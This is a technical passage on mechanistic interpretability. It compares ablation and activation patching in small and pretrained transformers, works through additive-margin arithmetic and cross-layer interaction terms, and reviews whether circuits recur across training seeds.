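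Seed 44 meets both requirements in each of two ablations. Removing a single direction from one attention head made the network use the inverted reading on 93% of plus inputs, while it still answered 96.3% of minus inputs correctly. When Khemais also removed the carrier directions of the MLP in the same layer, the network used the literal reading on 97.7% of minus inputs and answered 99.7% of plus inputs correctly.

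The larger removal therefore restored the behaviour that the smaller one had destroyed, and destroyed the one it had spared.

### Why removing more reversed the collapse

A network whose components make additive contributions can behave like this. Suppose the head contributes 5 to the margin after a plus sign and −5 after a minus sign, the MLP contributes −3 and −7, and the rest of the network contributes 2 in both cases.

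| Removed | Margin after plus | Margin after minus | Reading used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | −10 | Correct on both |
| Head | −1 | −5 | Inverted on both |
| MLP | 7 | −3 | Correct on both |
| Head and MLP | 2 | 2 | Literal on both |

The head contributes most to distinguishing the markers. The MLP contributes less, and mainly pushes both inputs towards the inverted reading. With the head removed, the network therefore gives the inverted reading for both inputs. If the MLP is removed as well, the network gives the literal reading for both, because its remaining components weakly prefer it. Both components would pass the patching threshold, with recoveries of 0.71 for the head and 0.29 for the MLP.

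The mean margin in this example is −3. Removing the head alone subtracts 5 from one margin and −5 from the other, a symmetric change that leaves the mean at −3. Removing both components subtracts 2 and −12, an average of −5, which raises the mean margin to 2. This larger removal violates the symmetry condition, and the violation does not require any interaction between the components.

Khemais offers this as one of two explanations for seed 44. The other is that the MLP reads the residual stream after the head has written to it, so removing the head changes what the MLP computes. The additive calculation ignores this change, which could alter the balance between the two readings. Khemais proves that the calculation makes no such error when only an MLP is removed, but both ablations in seed 44 remove a head.

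His measurements favour the explanation based on asymmetry. For the head and MLP together, the mean amount removed was 6.3 logits in magnitude, while the mean margin was 4.2. The direction of the collapses implies that both numbers are negative. Subtracting −6.3 from −4.2 gives 2.1, which is on the literal side, as in the invented network.

This result does not rule out a contribution from the interaction. If the 6.3 comes from comparing the intact network with the edited one, it includes any change that removing the head caused in the MLP. Such changes are common in larger models. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in one or two neurons that carried just over half of a language model's preference between "true" and "false". In four models, 68 of the 81 later directions they examined changed their contribution roughly in proportion to that signal, and most opposed it.

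A direct test on seed 44 would remove the same directions from the head and the MLP while fixing the rest of the MLP's output at its value in the intact network. If the network still switched to the literal reading, the interaction would not be necessary for the reversal.

### How often the criterion applies

Trained networks never satisfy two exact equalities, so Khemais also derived a version with tolerances. The margins after a removal are $\bar g - \bar q \pm \frac{1}{2}\Psi$. Both must therefore be on the same side of zero as $\bar g$ whenever

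$$|\bar g| > |\bar q| + \tfrac{1}{2}|\Psi| .$$

The removal of 4.3 and −3.9 passes this test because 1 is greater than 0.2 + 0.1. The removal of 2 and −6 fails because 1 is less than 2, even though it leaves both margins at 3. The test uses only the size of $\bar q$, so a push further onto the surviving branch counts against a removal as much as a push away from it.

Khemais applied the test to all 39 sets of carriers in the five networks, with 120 matched pairs for each set. The test certified a collapse in 10.0% of the 4,680 cases. Both margins were on the same side as the mean margin in 44.5% of cases, so the test did not certify most collapses of this kind. The 44.5% excludes collapses onto the opposite branch, such as the one after the larger removal in seed 44.

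The test is strict partly because the mean margin averages a positive margin and a negative one, which largely cancel. The median size of this mean was 8% of the difference between the two margins. The mean amount removed had a median of 14% of that difference, and the remaining contrast had a median of 21%.

The test was better at ranking ablations than at certifying them. Sets of carriers that passed on fewer than 5% of pairs produced a collapse on 32% of pairs on average, compared with 57% for sets that passed on 5% to 25% of pairs and 88% for sets that passed more often. The single head in seed 44 had the best result, passing on 71.7% of pairs and producing a collapse on 96.7%. The head and MLP together passed on 0.8%.

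For a small network, it is simpler to run the edited network and look at its answers, but measuring $\bar q$ and $\Psi$ shows why an ablation did or did not produce a collapse. A large $\Psi$ means that other components still distinguish the markers, while a large $\bar q$ means that the ablation also removed a general push towards one reading.

The remaining contrast can also be measured in pretrained models. In *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, Khemais (2026) removed circuits that a 1.5-billion-parameter model uses to choose between two names. For four pairs of names, 17% to 40% of the original contrast remained, and for a fifth pair, 76%.

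### Recall in both directions

The relabelling is an unusual feature of the marker task, so Khemais trained one more network on a different conditional rule. Each input had four pairs drawn from 12 symbols, followed by a marker and a displayed symbol. The network had to give the value of a displayed key after the forward marker, and the key of a displayed value after the reverse marker. For the list "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1", the correct answer is 3 when the forward marker is followed by C, and C when the reverse marker is followed by 3.

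The two inputs in each pair here have different correct answers, unlike the matched pairs of the marker task. The margin is the logit of the value minus the logit of the key, and a collapse means the network gives the higher logit to 3 on both inputs or to C on both. This is a looser sense of collapse, because a network that answers 3 when the displayed symbol is 3 has repeated that symbol and has not necessarily applied the forward lookup to it.

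The network had three layers with three heads each and vectors of 48 numbers. It reached 99.5% accuracy on forward recall and 98.5% on reverse recall. At the original threshold of 0.25, patching found only two carriers, the MLPs in layers 1 and 2, with recoveries of 0.88 and 0.35. Two carriers allow only three different removals, so Khemais lowered the threshold to 0.15. This added the MLP in layer 3 and a head in layer 1, with recoveries of 0.19 and 0.18, and gave 15 possible removals. Every other component had a recovery of 0.09 or below.

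Reversals also occurred in this task. For one pair of inputs, removing the first layer's MLP made the network prefer the same answer on both inputs, and removing that layer's head as well switched it to the other answer. In another case, with the MLPs of layers 1 and 3 already removed, removing the layer 2 MLP as well reversed the preference.

These reversals were much rarer than in seed 44. Four components give 50 combinations of a smaller set and a larger set that contains it. Khemais checked each combination on 60 pairs of inputs and found eight reversals in 3,000 comparisons, all on the same two pairs of inputs. Some of the larger removals also damaged the network less systematically, and up to 47.5% of answers were neither the key nor the value in question. The experiment therefore shows that a reversal can occur without a relabelling, but it does not show that whole networks often switch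 from one branch to the other.

### Single and double dissociation

A dissociation is single if damage to one part of a system destroys one function and spares another, and double if damage to a second part does the reverse. Researchers studying brain injuries use dissociations to argue that two functions are independent and to assign them to particular regions. Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016) explain in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* that a single dissociation may only reflect general damage. In the marker task, for example, minus inputs need an extra step, so an ablation might cause errors only on these inputs because it weakened the whole network and the harder inputs failed first.

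Removing the head in seed 44 instead made the network misread the plus inputs, which need no relabelling, while it still handled the minus inputs. General damage is unlikely to explain this result. Together with the larger removal, it gives a double dissociation in behaviour, since each removal made the network fail on a different format while it still handled the other.

The results do not support assigning one format to the head and the other to the MLP. With both the head and the MLP's carrier directions removed, the network answered 99.7% of plus inputs correctly, so the head is necessary for plus inputs only while those directions are present. The results also do not establish that the MLP is necessary for minus inputs, because Khemais reports error rates for removing the head alone and for removing both components, but not for removing the MLP alone. In the invented network with the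 same pattern, removing the MLP alone caused no mistakes.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) reports a more conventional double dissociation in pretrained language models. The study used patching to rank attention heads in two ways. One score measured how much a head helped copy the next token of a random sequence. The other measured how much it raised the probability of the second token of a name or word before the model had produced the first, which suggests that the head carries the whole word. The two rankings had few top heads in common.

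The researchers then removed the top heads on each list by replacing their outputs with their averages. Without the heads that copy single tokens, Llama-2-7b could no longer copy nonsense sequences but could still translate. Without the heads that copy whole words, it was worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but could still copy nonsense. It could still copy English words after either removal, presumably because either group of heads can do this. With 32 of the token-copying heads removed, the model paraphrased a sentence it was asked to repeat.

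That experiment is much better evidence for a division of labour than the one in seed 44, because neither set of removed parts includes the other. But the division is not complete. It was weaker for single-token words, and removing the token-copying heads gave less clear results in Pythia-6.9b than in the other three models.

Even separate removals can be misleading. *Systemic neuropsychology* cites a long line of research showing that double dissociations can arise in distributed networks without separate modules. Zavaglia and colleagues describe a related example from the brain, the Sprague effect, in which a second injury partly restores vision lost after the first. They conclude that identifying what each region contributes would require testing every combination of damaged and intact regions.

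Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, found the same effect in a small network that played the video game Space Invaders. The most damaging single connection to remove ran from an output unit to itself. This unit selected "no action", and the connection kept its activity low. Without the connection, the unit became overactive and the player mostly did nothing. Also removing one of the unit's inputs restored the score, because that input carried the signal the connection had been suppressing. Removing the input alone did no harm.

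Fakhar and Hilgetag worked out the mechanism by removing connections in many combinations and then examining the activity of the units involved. Removing the whole "no action" unit, with all 11 of its connections, had little effect on the score, so a researcher who removed only whole units would have thought it unimportant. Removing only single connections would have made the unit's connection to itself seem indispensable.

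In seed 44, the second removal also restored a lost behaviour, but the network lost another. The similarity is a reason to look for a component whose influence the head normally counteracts. For plus inputs, the MLP is a plausible candidate, as in the invented network, where the MLP pushes towards the inverted reading and the head outweighs it.

### Two pathways that compete for the answer

In a related experiment, Catruna and Radoi (2026) removed two heads one at a time, so neither removal included the other. Their paper, *Induction in Both Directions*, studies masked-diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. They trained small transformers without MLP layers on web text and examined the circuits in six of them, three with two layers and three with three layers.

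Each network had a strong previous-token head and a strong next-token head in its first layer. At a hidden position, these heads supply the tokens on the left and right. Induction heads in the next layer use these tokens to find where the same neighbours occurred before and copy the token between them.

To separate the two pathways, Catruna and Radoi wrote prompts in which the neighbours supported different answers. For example, the network has to fill the gap in "X _ Y" when the visible text contains both "X A Q", which supports A through the left neighbour, and "J B Y", which supports B through the right. The networks gave the two answers nearly equal probability. The difference in log-probability ranged from −0.01 to 0.32, compared with 2.1 to 2.8 when both neighbours supported A.

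Replacing the previous-token head's output with an average shifted the prediction towards B, and doing the same to the next-token head shifted it towards A. Each head therefore contributes evidence for one answer, and when it is removed, the other head's evidence determines the prediction. This is a double dissociation between two sources of evidence, although the effect is a shift in probability between two valid answers.

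In the marker task, the marker makes only one reading correct. The network has to keep the other reading from determining the answer, so removing a component can expose a bias toward that reading, which the network normally overcomes. In the conflict prompts, by contrast, both pathways already influence the prediction, and removing one only changes the balance between them.

The pathways are also less separate on ordinary repeated sequences, where both neighbours support the same answer. Catruna and Radoi measured copying from earlier text with an induction score, which is how much repetition raised the log-probability of the right token. The score was between 3.54 and 4.73. Removing the previous-token head lowered it by 2.07 to 3.30, and removing the next-token head lowered it by 1.62 to 3.30. In every network, the two losses added up to more than the full score. Catruna and Radoi attribute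 this to the copying step that both heads feed, which works poorly when either head is missing.

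## Why patching and ablation disagree

Patching and ablation can give opposite results for the same component, even in a network whose components never influence one another. The effect of a patch depends on how much the component's output differs between two inputs, while the effect of an ablation depends on how large that output is on one of them. Components in real networks do influence one another, which is a second reason the results can differ.

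### Differences and levels

Khemais derives the first source from a model in which contributions to the margin, the difference between two answers' logits, simply add up:

$$s(x) = s_0(x) + \sum_i \beta_i\,\alpha_i(x).$$

Here $\alpha_i(x)$ is the level of carrier $i$ on input $x$, or how strongly it writes along its own direction in the residual stream. The constant $\beta_i$ is the change in the margin per unit of level, and $s_0(x)$ comes from the rest of the network.

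Take two inputs, $A$ with a positive margin and $B$ with a negative one. Patching carrier $i$ from $A$ into $B$, or ablating it on $B$, changes the margin of $B$ by

$$\text{patching: } \beta_i\big(\alpha_i(A) - \alpha_i(B)\big), \qquad \text{ablation: } -\beta_i\,\alpha_i(B).$$

Khemais gives an example with three equal carriers. Suppose each has $\beta = 1$, a level of 1 on $A$ and a level of −0.5 on $B$. If the rest of the network contributes 0.5 on both inputs, the margin is 3.5 on $A$ and −1 on $B$. Patching any one carrier adds 1.5 to the margin on $B$, which becomes 0.5, so the answer flips. Ablating any one carrier adds only 0.5, which leaves the margin at −0.5 and the answer unchanged. Ablating two brings the margin to zero, and ablating all three brings it to 0.5.

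A researcher who only used patching would conclude that each carrier controls the answer, but one who only ablated carriers one at a time might conclude that none of them matters.

The opposite disagreement is just as easy to construct. The table shows four carriers, each with $\beta = 1$, in networks where the margin of $B$ starts at −1.

| Level on A | Level on B | Margin of B after patching | Margin of B after ablation | What flips the answer |
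|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | Patching only |
| −2 | −2 | −1 | 1 | Ablation only |
| 0 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Both |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | Neither |

The second carrier has the same level on both inputs, like a component that supplies only position information, so patching cannot detect it. The third carrier has a level of zero on $A$, so patching from $A$ and ablating are the same operation.

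Replacing a carrier's level with any number $m$ changes the margin of $B$ by $\beta_i(m - \alpha_i(B))$. Patching sets $m$ to the level on $A$, and zero ablation sets it to 0. Mean ablation over this pair of inputs would set it to the average of the two levels, which would change the margin half as much as patching does. Patching and ablation therefore disagree partly because they use different replacement values, which can also make two ablations disagree.

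### One MLP in a trained network

Khemais found a disagreement of this kind in another network trained on the marker task, where a marker determines how to read the queried symbol. The patching search returned a single component, the MLP in the first layer. On 20 new matched pairs, patching it gave a median recovery of 1.043 and flipped the network's answer in 85% of cases.

Ablating the weights that feed the same component left the network correct on 57% of inputs in the receiving format. Nearly all its mistakes were literal readings, which together with correct answers made up 99.3% of its answers. The network could still look up values, but it often applied the wrong reading first.

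Khemais treats the recovery above 1 and the modest effect of the ablation as two signs of redundancy, as in the example with three carriers. However, the example does not support reading a recovery above 1 this way. Each of its patches adds 1.5 to a margin that differs by 4.5 between the inputs, so the recovery is only one third. A patch flips the answer once the margin crosses zero, but recovery exceeds 1 only if the patch restores more than the whole difference.

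In the additive model, a single patch can give a recovery above 1 only if the rest of the network's contribution differs in the opposite direction. If one carrier's contribution differs by 5 between the inputs and everything else differs by −0.5, the total difference is 4.5 and patching the carrier gives a recovery of 1.11. A median recovery of 1.043 therefore suggests slight opposition from other components or a later layer that responds nonlinearly, and is not evidence of spare copies.

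The two interventions may also have differed in scope. A patch replaces the MLP's whole output, while Khemais's weight edits usually remove only a few directions. If he did the same here, the ablation may have left some of the signal intact. He does not report the MLP's levels on the two inputs, which would show how much of the disagreement the formulas explain.

### Why joint ablations do not add up

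The additive model assumes that a component's output stays the same no matter which other components the researcher removes. This is false even within one layer, because the MLP reads the residual stream after the attention heads have written to it.

Let $r$ be the stream after attention, $\eta$ the part of a head's output that the ablation removes, and $g$ the normalisation step and MLP taken together. Let $Q$ be the projection onto the directions removed from the MLP's output, with $Q = 0$ if the MLP is left alone. The additive model predicts that the surviving MLP output is $(I-Q)\,g(r)$, but the edited network computes $(I-Q)\,g(r-\eta)$. The interaction is the difference:

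$$\Delta = (I-Q)\big[g(r-\eta) - g(r)\big] = (I-Q)\big[-Dg(r)\,\eta - R\big], \qquad \|R\| \le \Lambda \|\eta\|^2 .$$

$Dg(r)$ is the matrix of slopes of $g$ at $r$, so the first term is what a linear MLP with those slopes would do. $R$ corrects for curvature, and $\Lambda$ bounds the curvature of $g$ between $r-\eta$ and $r$.

For example, suppose a layer's stream is a single number. After attention it is 3, of which 1 comes from the head. The MLP adds the square of its input, which is 9, so the layer's output is 12.

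| Removed | Output | Drop in output | Drop predicted by the additive model | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 + 9 = 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Head | 2 + 4 = 6 | 6 | 1 | −5 |
| MLP | 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Head and MLP | 2 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Removing the head takes away its own 1 and also shrinks the MLP's output from 9 to 4. The slope of the square at 3 is 6, so the first-order term is −6, and a curvature correction of 1 brings the interaction to −5. If the head had contributed only 0.1, the first-order term would be −0.6 and the interaction −0.59, about a tenth as large as before. The correction would be only 0.01.

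Only the correction is second order in the head's contribution. The interaction as a whole shrinks roughly in proportion to that contribution, so its relative size can be as large for a weak head as for a strong one.

When a researcher removes only the MLP, $\eta$ is zero, so the MLP reads the same stream as before and the interaction vanishes. This holds only at the MLP's own layer, because every later layer still reads a changed stream. The interaction also vanishes in the last row of the table, but only because no part of the MLP remains. Khemais removes a few directions from an MLP, and the output of the rest still changes when the head is removed.

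The last row also shows why "independent" needs a definition. In the intact layer, the head contributes 1 and the MLP contributes 9, which add up to the joint drop of 10. Removing each one separately causes drops of 6 and 9, which add up to 15. The second sum is 5 too large because removing the head also removes 5 of the MLP's contribution, so both drops include that 5.

In his companion paper, Khemais derives a value for $\Lambda$ from the trained weights. None of the 1,200 curvatures he sampled in the marker-task networks exceeded this value, but it was 650 to 2,400 times larger than the largest curvature he found. It therefore confirms that the correction is second order but is too large to give a useful estimate of the correction's size.

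### When the additive model predicts the edited network

Khemais tested whether the interaction explains where the additive model fails. For each of the 39 sets of carriers in his five marker-task networks, he measured the largest gap on any tested input between the margin the additive model predicted and the edited network's actual margin. He compared this gap with the share of inputs on which the additive model predicted the edited network's answer correctly. The rank correlation was −0.83, so larger interactions went with worse predictions. In the network trained for recall in both directions, the correlation was −0.90 over 15 sets.

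Some of this correlation is built in, because the first measure is the error in the predicted margin and the second depends on whether that error is large enough to change the predicted answer. Almost any network should therefore show a negative correlation. The measurements also show that the errors in these networks are large enough, relative to the margins, to make many predictions wrong. The 39 sets overlap heavily and come from only five networks, so they are far from 39 independent tests.

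Khemais tested a sharper claim, that the size of the interaction separates the sets the additive model describes well from the rest, and it failed. The model counted as describing a set well if it predicted at least 90% of answers and came within 0.10 of the rates of both systematic mistakes. In the first 14 sets, the interaction was at most 6.78 logits for every set described well and at least 9.95 for every other set. Khemais fixed this gap as a rule and applied it to all 39 sets with new inputs. Nine sets broke the rule, six of them among the 25 new ones, and seven fell inside the gap. The interaction reached 10.41 logits in sets described well and went as low as 4.49 in the others.

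Even among the original 14 sets, three crossed the threshold when Khemais measured them again. He withdrew the threshold but kept the correlation, which was −0.85 on the 25 new sets alone. Among the 23 sets with a nonzero interaction, the additive model did well on 7 of the 8 with the smallest interactions, 6 of the middle 8 and 1 of the 7 with the largest.

Measuring the interaction requires running the edited network, and that run already shows the edit's actual effect. The measurement can therefore explain why a prediction failed, but it doesn't remove the need to run the experiment.

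### Carriers in different layers

Researchers often remove components from several layers at once. For that case, Khemais splits the total prediction error into a term for each affected layer and a remainder. To get a layer's term, he edits only that layer's carriers and compares the result with the additive prediction for that edit alone. The remainder is whatever these terms leave unexplained. For two layers it is

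$$R_\times = s(\text{both edited}) - s(\text{first edited}) - s(\text{second edited}) + s(\text{neither edited}).$$

Here is an invented case with one carrier in each of two layers.

| Edited | Predicted margin | Actual margin | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| First layer | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Second layer | 2.5 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Both | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two same-layer terms add up to −1 and the remainder is 0.5 − 1 − 2 + 4 = 1.5, so the total error is 0.5. The total is smaller in magnitude than either part because the parts have opposite signs.

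Khemais found the same kind of cancellation in the trained networks. Of his 39 sets of carriers, 18 involved more than one layer, and he measured each of those 18 on 80 pairs of inputs. The median size was 0.31 logits for the sum of the same-layer terms, 0.59 for the cross-layer remainder and 0.30 for the total. The remainder was larger than the total in 63% of the 1,440 measurements. These medians are lower than the figures in the failed threshold partly because each of those figures was the largest gap over many inputs.

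In one network, removing a head from layer 1 and another from layer 2 gave a median same-layer sum of 3.85 logits but a median total interaction of 0.11 logits. A small total interaction is therefore not evidence that the components act independently.

The split is exact because Khemais defines the remainder by subtraction, but he has no useful limit on the remainder's size. An edit in layer 1 changes the input to layer 2, but not the reverse, so he would need to limit how much a change can grow across all the layers between the two edits. He derived a limit on how much a single attention head responds to a change at one earlier position, and it held at all 12 places he checked in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a pretrained language model. But the version computed from the weights alone was typically more than 100,000 times too large, and multiplying such factors over several layers would make the limit meaningless.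 He also looked for a rule that predicts the remainder's sign and found none.

In the same model, Khemais measured three pairs of components that help choose between two names. Each pair consisted of a head and an MLP from different layers. The effect of removing both components together differed from the sum of their separate effects by 7%, 12% and 33% of the separate effects' combined size.

### Interactions inside patching results

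Patching has an interaction problem of its own. In the additive model, restoring a component's clean output changes the margin by the same amount as corrupting it. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, proved that in a real network the two effects differ by an interaction between the component and everything that bypasses it:

$$\text{effect of corrupting} = \text{effect of restoring} + \text{interaction}.$$

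Statisticians use the term "pure indirect effect" for the effect of restoring a component, because it includes only what flows through that component. The interaction is negative when either of two heads can supply the answer alone, and positive when the answer requires both.

The table shows results for four attention heads in GPT-2 small on sentences where the model has to name the person who receives something. The corrupted sentences use new names and repeat none of them. Each figure is the average change in the logit difference between the two names over 1,000 sentence pairs.

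| Head | Effect of restoring | Effect of corrupting | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover (layer 9, head 9) | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 |
| Induction head (layer 5, head 5) | 0.020 | 1.082 | 1.062 |
| Previous-token head (layer 4, head 11) | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 |
| Negative name mover (layer 10, head 7) | −1.614 | −1.249 | 0.365 |

Restoring ranks the name mover first of 144 heads and the induction head nineteenth, while corrupting ranks them twelfth and second. A search that only restored components would nearly miss the induction head and would rank the previous-token head 62nd, because both heads help the model only in combination with other heads that have no repeated name to work on in the corrupted sentence.

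Vaidyanathan and colleagues also proved that the interaction is at most the product of three quantities: the change in the component's output between the two inputs, the change in what bypasses the component, and the largest curvature of the later layers. The interaction is therefore zero when later layers respond linearly, and it tends to be small when the two inputs are similar. In GPT-2 small, the two ways of ranking heads had a correlation of 0.996 when the inputs differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. On the sentences with names, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted sentence swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used new ones. With new names in GPT-2 medium, the correlation fell to 0.15.

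The patching and ablation rankings agree when the inputs are similar, but partly because the similarity keeps some components from ranking highly. When the corrupted sentence only swaps the names, both sentences contain a repetition at the same places, and all four induction heads drop out of the top 26. Tests on compiled networks are also unlikely to reveal a search method's errors with interacting components, because in 99 of 129 programs compiled with Tracr, the interaction was zero for every component and pair of inputs.

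Interactions between groups of heads can reverse a group's effect. Replacing the outputs of the 26 heads in the known circuit with corrupted ones lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact and lower it by 1.08 when the circuit's outputs are corrupted.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* finds backups by measuring every candidate twice. Checking for a negative interaction would be quicker, but it is not reliable. Four of the eight known backups behave like name movers, and all four had negative interactions, but removing the name movers changed the effect of three of them by less than 0.02. The same removal raised another backup's effect from 0.05 to 0.31, although its interaction was only −0.07. A head's interaction describes its relation to the rest of the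 network, so finding which components it depends on still requires removing components together.

### Swapping an output or setting it to zero

Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, turned the disagreement between interventions into a measurement. They replaced a component's output at the last position either with its output on another prompt or with zeros. If $Y$ is the margin between the right answer and a wrong one, and $Y'$ is the margin after the intervention, their score for each is

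$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - Y')^2\big]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)} .$$

A higher score for patching than for zeroing suggests that the component carries content specific to the prompt. The reverse suggests that the network mainly needs the component to be present.

Suppose a component adds $\mu + c$ to the margin, where $\mu$ is constant and $c$ varies between prompts with mean zero and variance $C$. Swapping in the component's output from another, independently chosen prompt changes the margin by the difference between two values of $c$, which has a mean square of $2C$. Zeroing the output removes both $\mu$ and $c$, so the change has a mean square of $C + \mu^2$. By this measure, swapping changes the margin more than zeroing exactly when $C$ is greater than $\mu^2$.

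For example, a component that contributes 5 on half the prompts and −1 on the rest gives 18 for swapping and 13 for zeroing. Adding 2 to every contribution makes them 7 and 1, which leaves swapping at 18 but raises zeroing to 25. Swapping therefore gives the larger value in the first case and zeroing in the second, although the component carries the same information about the prompt in both.

On questions about facts in GPT-2 small, the first MLP layer had the highest swapping score of the 24 attention and MLP layers, 2.31 times its zeroing score. Replacing its output on "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with its output on "Cologne Carnival can be found in" moved the right answer, Yahoo, from first place to 95th. Swaps did much less damage between prompts about the same kind of fact (0.081) than between prompts that differed in both subject and kind of fact (0.214), so the layer seems mainly to carry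 information about the kind of fact. On the sentences about who receives something, zeroing this layer did more damage than swapping it, which fits the point Guo and colleagues stress, that the label applies to a component on a particular task.

The ratio of 2.31 is a little too high for their explanation. Since $2C$ is at most twice $C + \mu^2$, a ratio above 2 requires something else, such as a nonlinear response in later layers. Sampling error could account for 2.31, but it is less likely to explain the 5.37 they report for the first MLP layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B.

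Wrong content also explains only part of the damage from a swap. Replacing the first MLP layer's output with random noise gave a score of 0.101, more than half of the 0.181 for a swap. This layer ranked only ninth when Guo and colleagues used zeroing, a standard measure of importance, but it ranked first under mean ablation. Its low rank was therefore specific to zeroing rather than a result of ablation in general.

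Guo and colleagues report no usable result for this layer on the task closest to recall, continuing a repeated sequence. Swapping the layer's output moved the correct token from first place to 3,408th in one example, and the score exceeded 1, its theoretical maximum. They take such a score as a sign that the swap has put the network into a state it never normally enters, and they exclude the case.

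### What the algebra settles

The formulas for differences and levels require only that contributions add up and that the margin is a linear function of the stream. They hold in any network that meets these conditions, trained or not, and are enough to prove that neither intervention can substitute for the other. The split into same-layer terms and a remainder also holds in any such network, as does the equation that links restoring to corrupting, which does not require additivity.

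The size of these disagreements has to be measured in particular networks, and there is little evidence so far. The overshooting MLP is a single case. The correlations and the cross-layer medians come from six very small networks that one researcher trained. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared rankings in several model families, but they interpreted the interactions of individual heads only in GPT-2 small, where earlier work had already established what the heads do.

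Khemais also tested five pairs of names on Qwen2.5-1.5B. He measured the share of the margin difference recovered by patching a circuit, then compared it with the effect of zeroing the same circuit on one input. The two differed by 0.22 to 0.85. The theory predicts no particular value for this gap, so the result confirms that patching and zeroing give different results in a pretrained model but does not test the formulas.

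Researchers can test the additive model directly in a small recall network. For each component, they can restore its output in the corrupted run, corrupt it in the clean run, and ablate it on both inputs. With ten components, that takes 42 runs per pair of inputs, including the two unmodified runs. If the model holds, restoring and corrupting will have equal effects, and both will equal the difference between the two ablation effects.

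## Whether the circuits recur across training runs and in larger models

Two networks trained on the same recall task from different random starts can be similar in three ways. They use the same algorithm if both copy each key to the next position and then match the query against the copies. They have the same roles if they also divide these steps among heads in the same way, for instance with one previous-token head in layer 1 and one induction head in layer 2. They use the same components if heads with the same numbers fill those roles.

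The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. The layer adds its heads' outputs, so swapping two heads along with all their weights leaves the sum unchanged. Two circuits do differ if the heads with a given role are in different layers, or if a different number of heads share that role.

### Six small retrieval networks

A researcher's web page, *Retrieval Motif Emergence in Small Transformers*, describes six training runs on inputs such as "Mara amber ; Ivo cedar ; Sera linen ; Q Ivo", for which the answer is "cedar". The networks had two layers with two heads each. Runs 4 to 6 below used lists of three pairs throughout, and the other three began with lists of two. All six networks answered essentially every test question correctly.

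The table shows which head's removal did the most damage, and which heads scored highest for routing (reading from the right place) and for copying the value.

| Run | Most damaging removal (accuracy lost) | Best routing head | Best copying head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Layer 1, head 0 (0.81) | Layer 2, head 1 | Layer 2, head 1 |
| 2 | Layer 1, head 0 (0.45) | Layer 2, head 1 | Layer 2, head 1 |
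| 3 | Layer 2, head 0 (0.79) | Layer 2, head 0 | Layer 2, head 0 |
| 4 | Layer 1, head 0 (0.70) | Layer 2, head 0 | Layer 2, head 1 |
| 5 | Layer 1, head 0 (0.73) | Layer 2, head 0 | Layer 2, head 0 |
| 6 | Layer 1, head 1 (0.68) | Layer 2, head 0 | Layer 2, head 0 |

According to the page, the same roles recur across runs, but the heads that fill them change. Much of the variation in the table is only in how the heads are numbered. The exceptions are run 3, where the most damaging removal was in layer 2, and run 4, where different heads scored best for routing and copying. Six runs on one researcher's page are weak evidence, but they fit the two-step lookup.

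The timing varied more. Validation accuracy reached 90% after 12 to 37 passes through the data, while the routing score crossed its threshold after 17 to 131 passes, and in one run it never did. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports the opposite for previous-token heads in the Pythia language models, which emerged at similar points in training across random seeds but varied in location.

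### Ten runs of one language model

*The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides much stronger evidence on variation between seeds. It examines ten training runs of Pythia-160M that differed only in the random seed. Each model had to name the recipient in a sentence, as in the examples with Mary and John. The researchers patched the last-token outputs of a set of heads from one prompt into another with a different answer, and counted how often the model switched to the first prompt's answer. They defined circuit size as the smallest number of heads that produced this switch on more than 90% of 1,000 prompt pairs.

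All ten models named the recipient correctly 91% to 99% of the time. One head was enough in two models, two heads in four models, and three heads in three models. In the tenth, no pair was enough, and the smallest set the search found had five heads. The counts of one, two and three are the true minimums for these prompts, because the researchers tested every head, and every pair in models where no single head was enough.

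A threshold can exaggerate such differences. A model whose best head works on 91% of prompts has a circuit of one head, while a model whose best head works on 89% needs at least two. But the best single head worked on 99.4% of prompts in one run and 23.6% in another, so the ten models do differ in how concentrated the signal is. Small samples can also produce false differences. In a related test on six GPT-2 models, estimates from 100 prompts wrongly put a set of heads above the threshold 38% of the time when the best set was half a percentage point below it.

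Patching only the last token identifies heads that deliver the answer there but misses heads that act at earlier tokens, such as previous-token heads, so the ten models could share more of their circuits than these numbers show. For induction, the task closest to recall, the search found no sufficient set of fewer than twelve heads in any run.

Smaller networks vary too. He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. All were 100% accurate, but ten needed two hidden units to carry the answer, nineteen needed three and one needed four. The five marker-task networks also had between two and four such units.

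### Comparing attention patterns between runs

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared heads without choosing a task. They trained 26 kinds of small language model, most of them 50 times each. For each head in one network, they found the head in the same layer of another network whose attention weights had the highest cosine similarity to its own. They then averaged these highest similarities over all the other networks. In a model with eight layers of eight heads, the average was about 1.0 in layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5.

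A score of 0.70 indicates less similarity than it may seem to, because attention weights are never negative and even unrelated patterns overlap. On nine tokens, a perfect previous-token head has a cosine similarity of 0.56 with a head that spreads its attention evenly over the current and earlier positions. The method also lets several heads match the same head in the other network, so it cannot show whether both networks use the same number of heads for a job.

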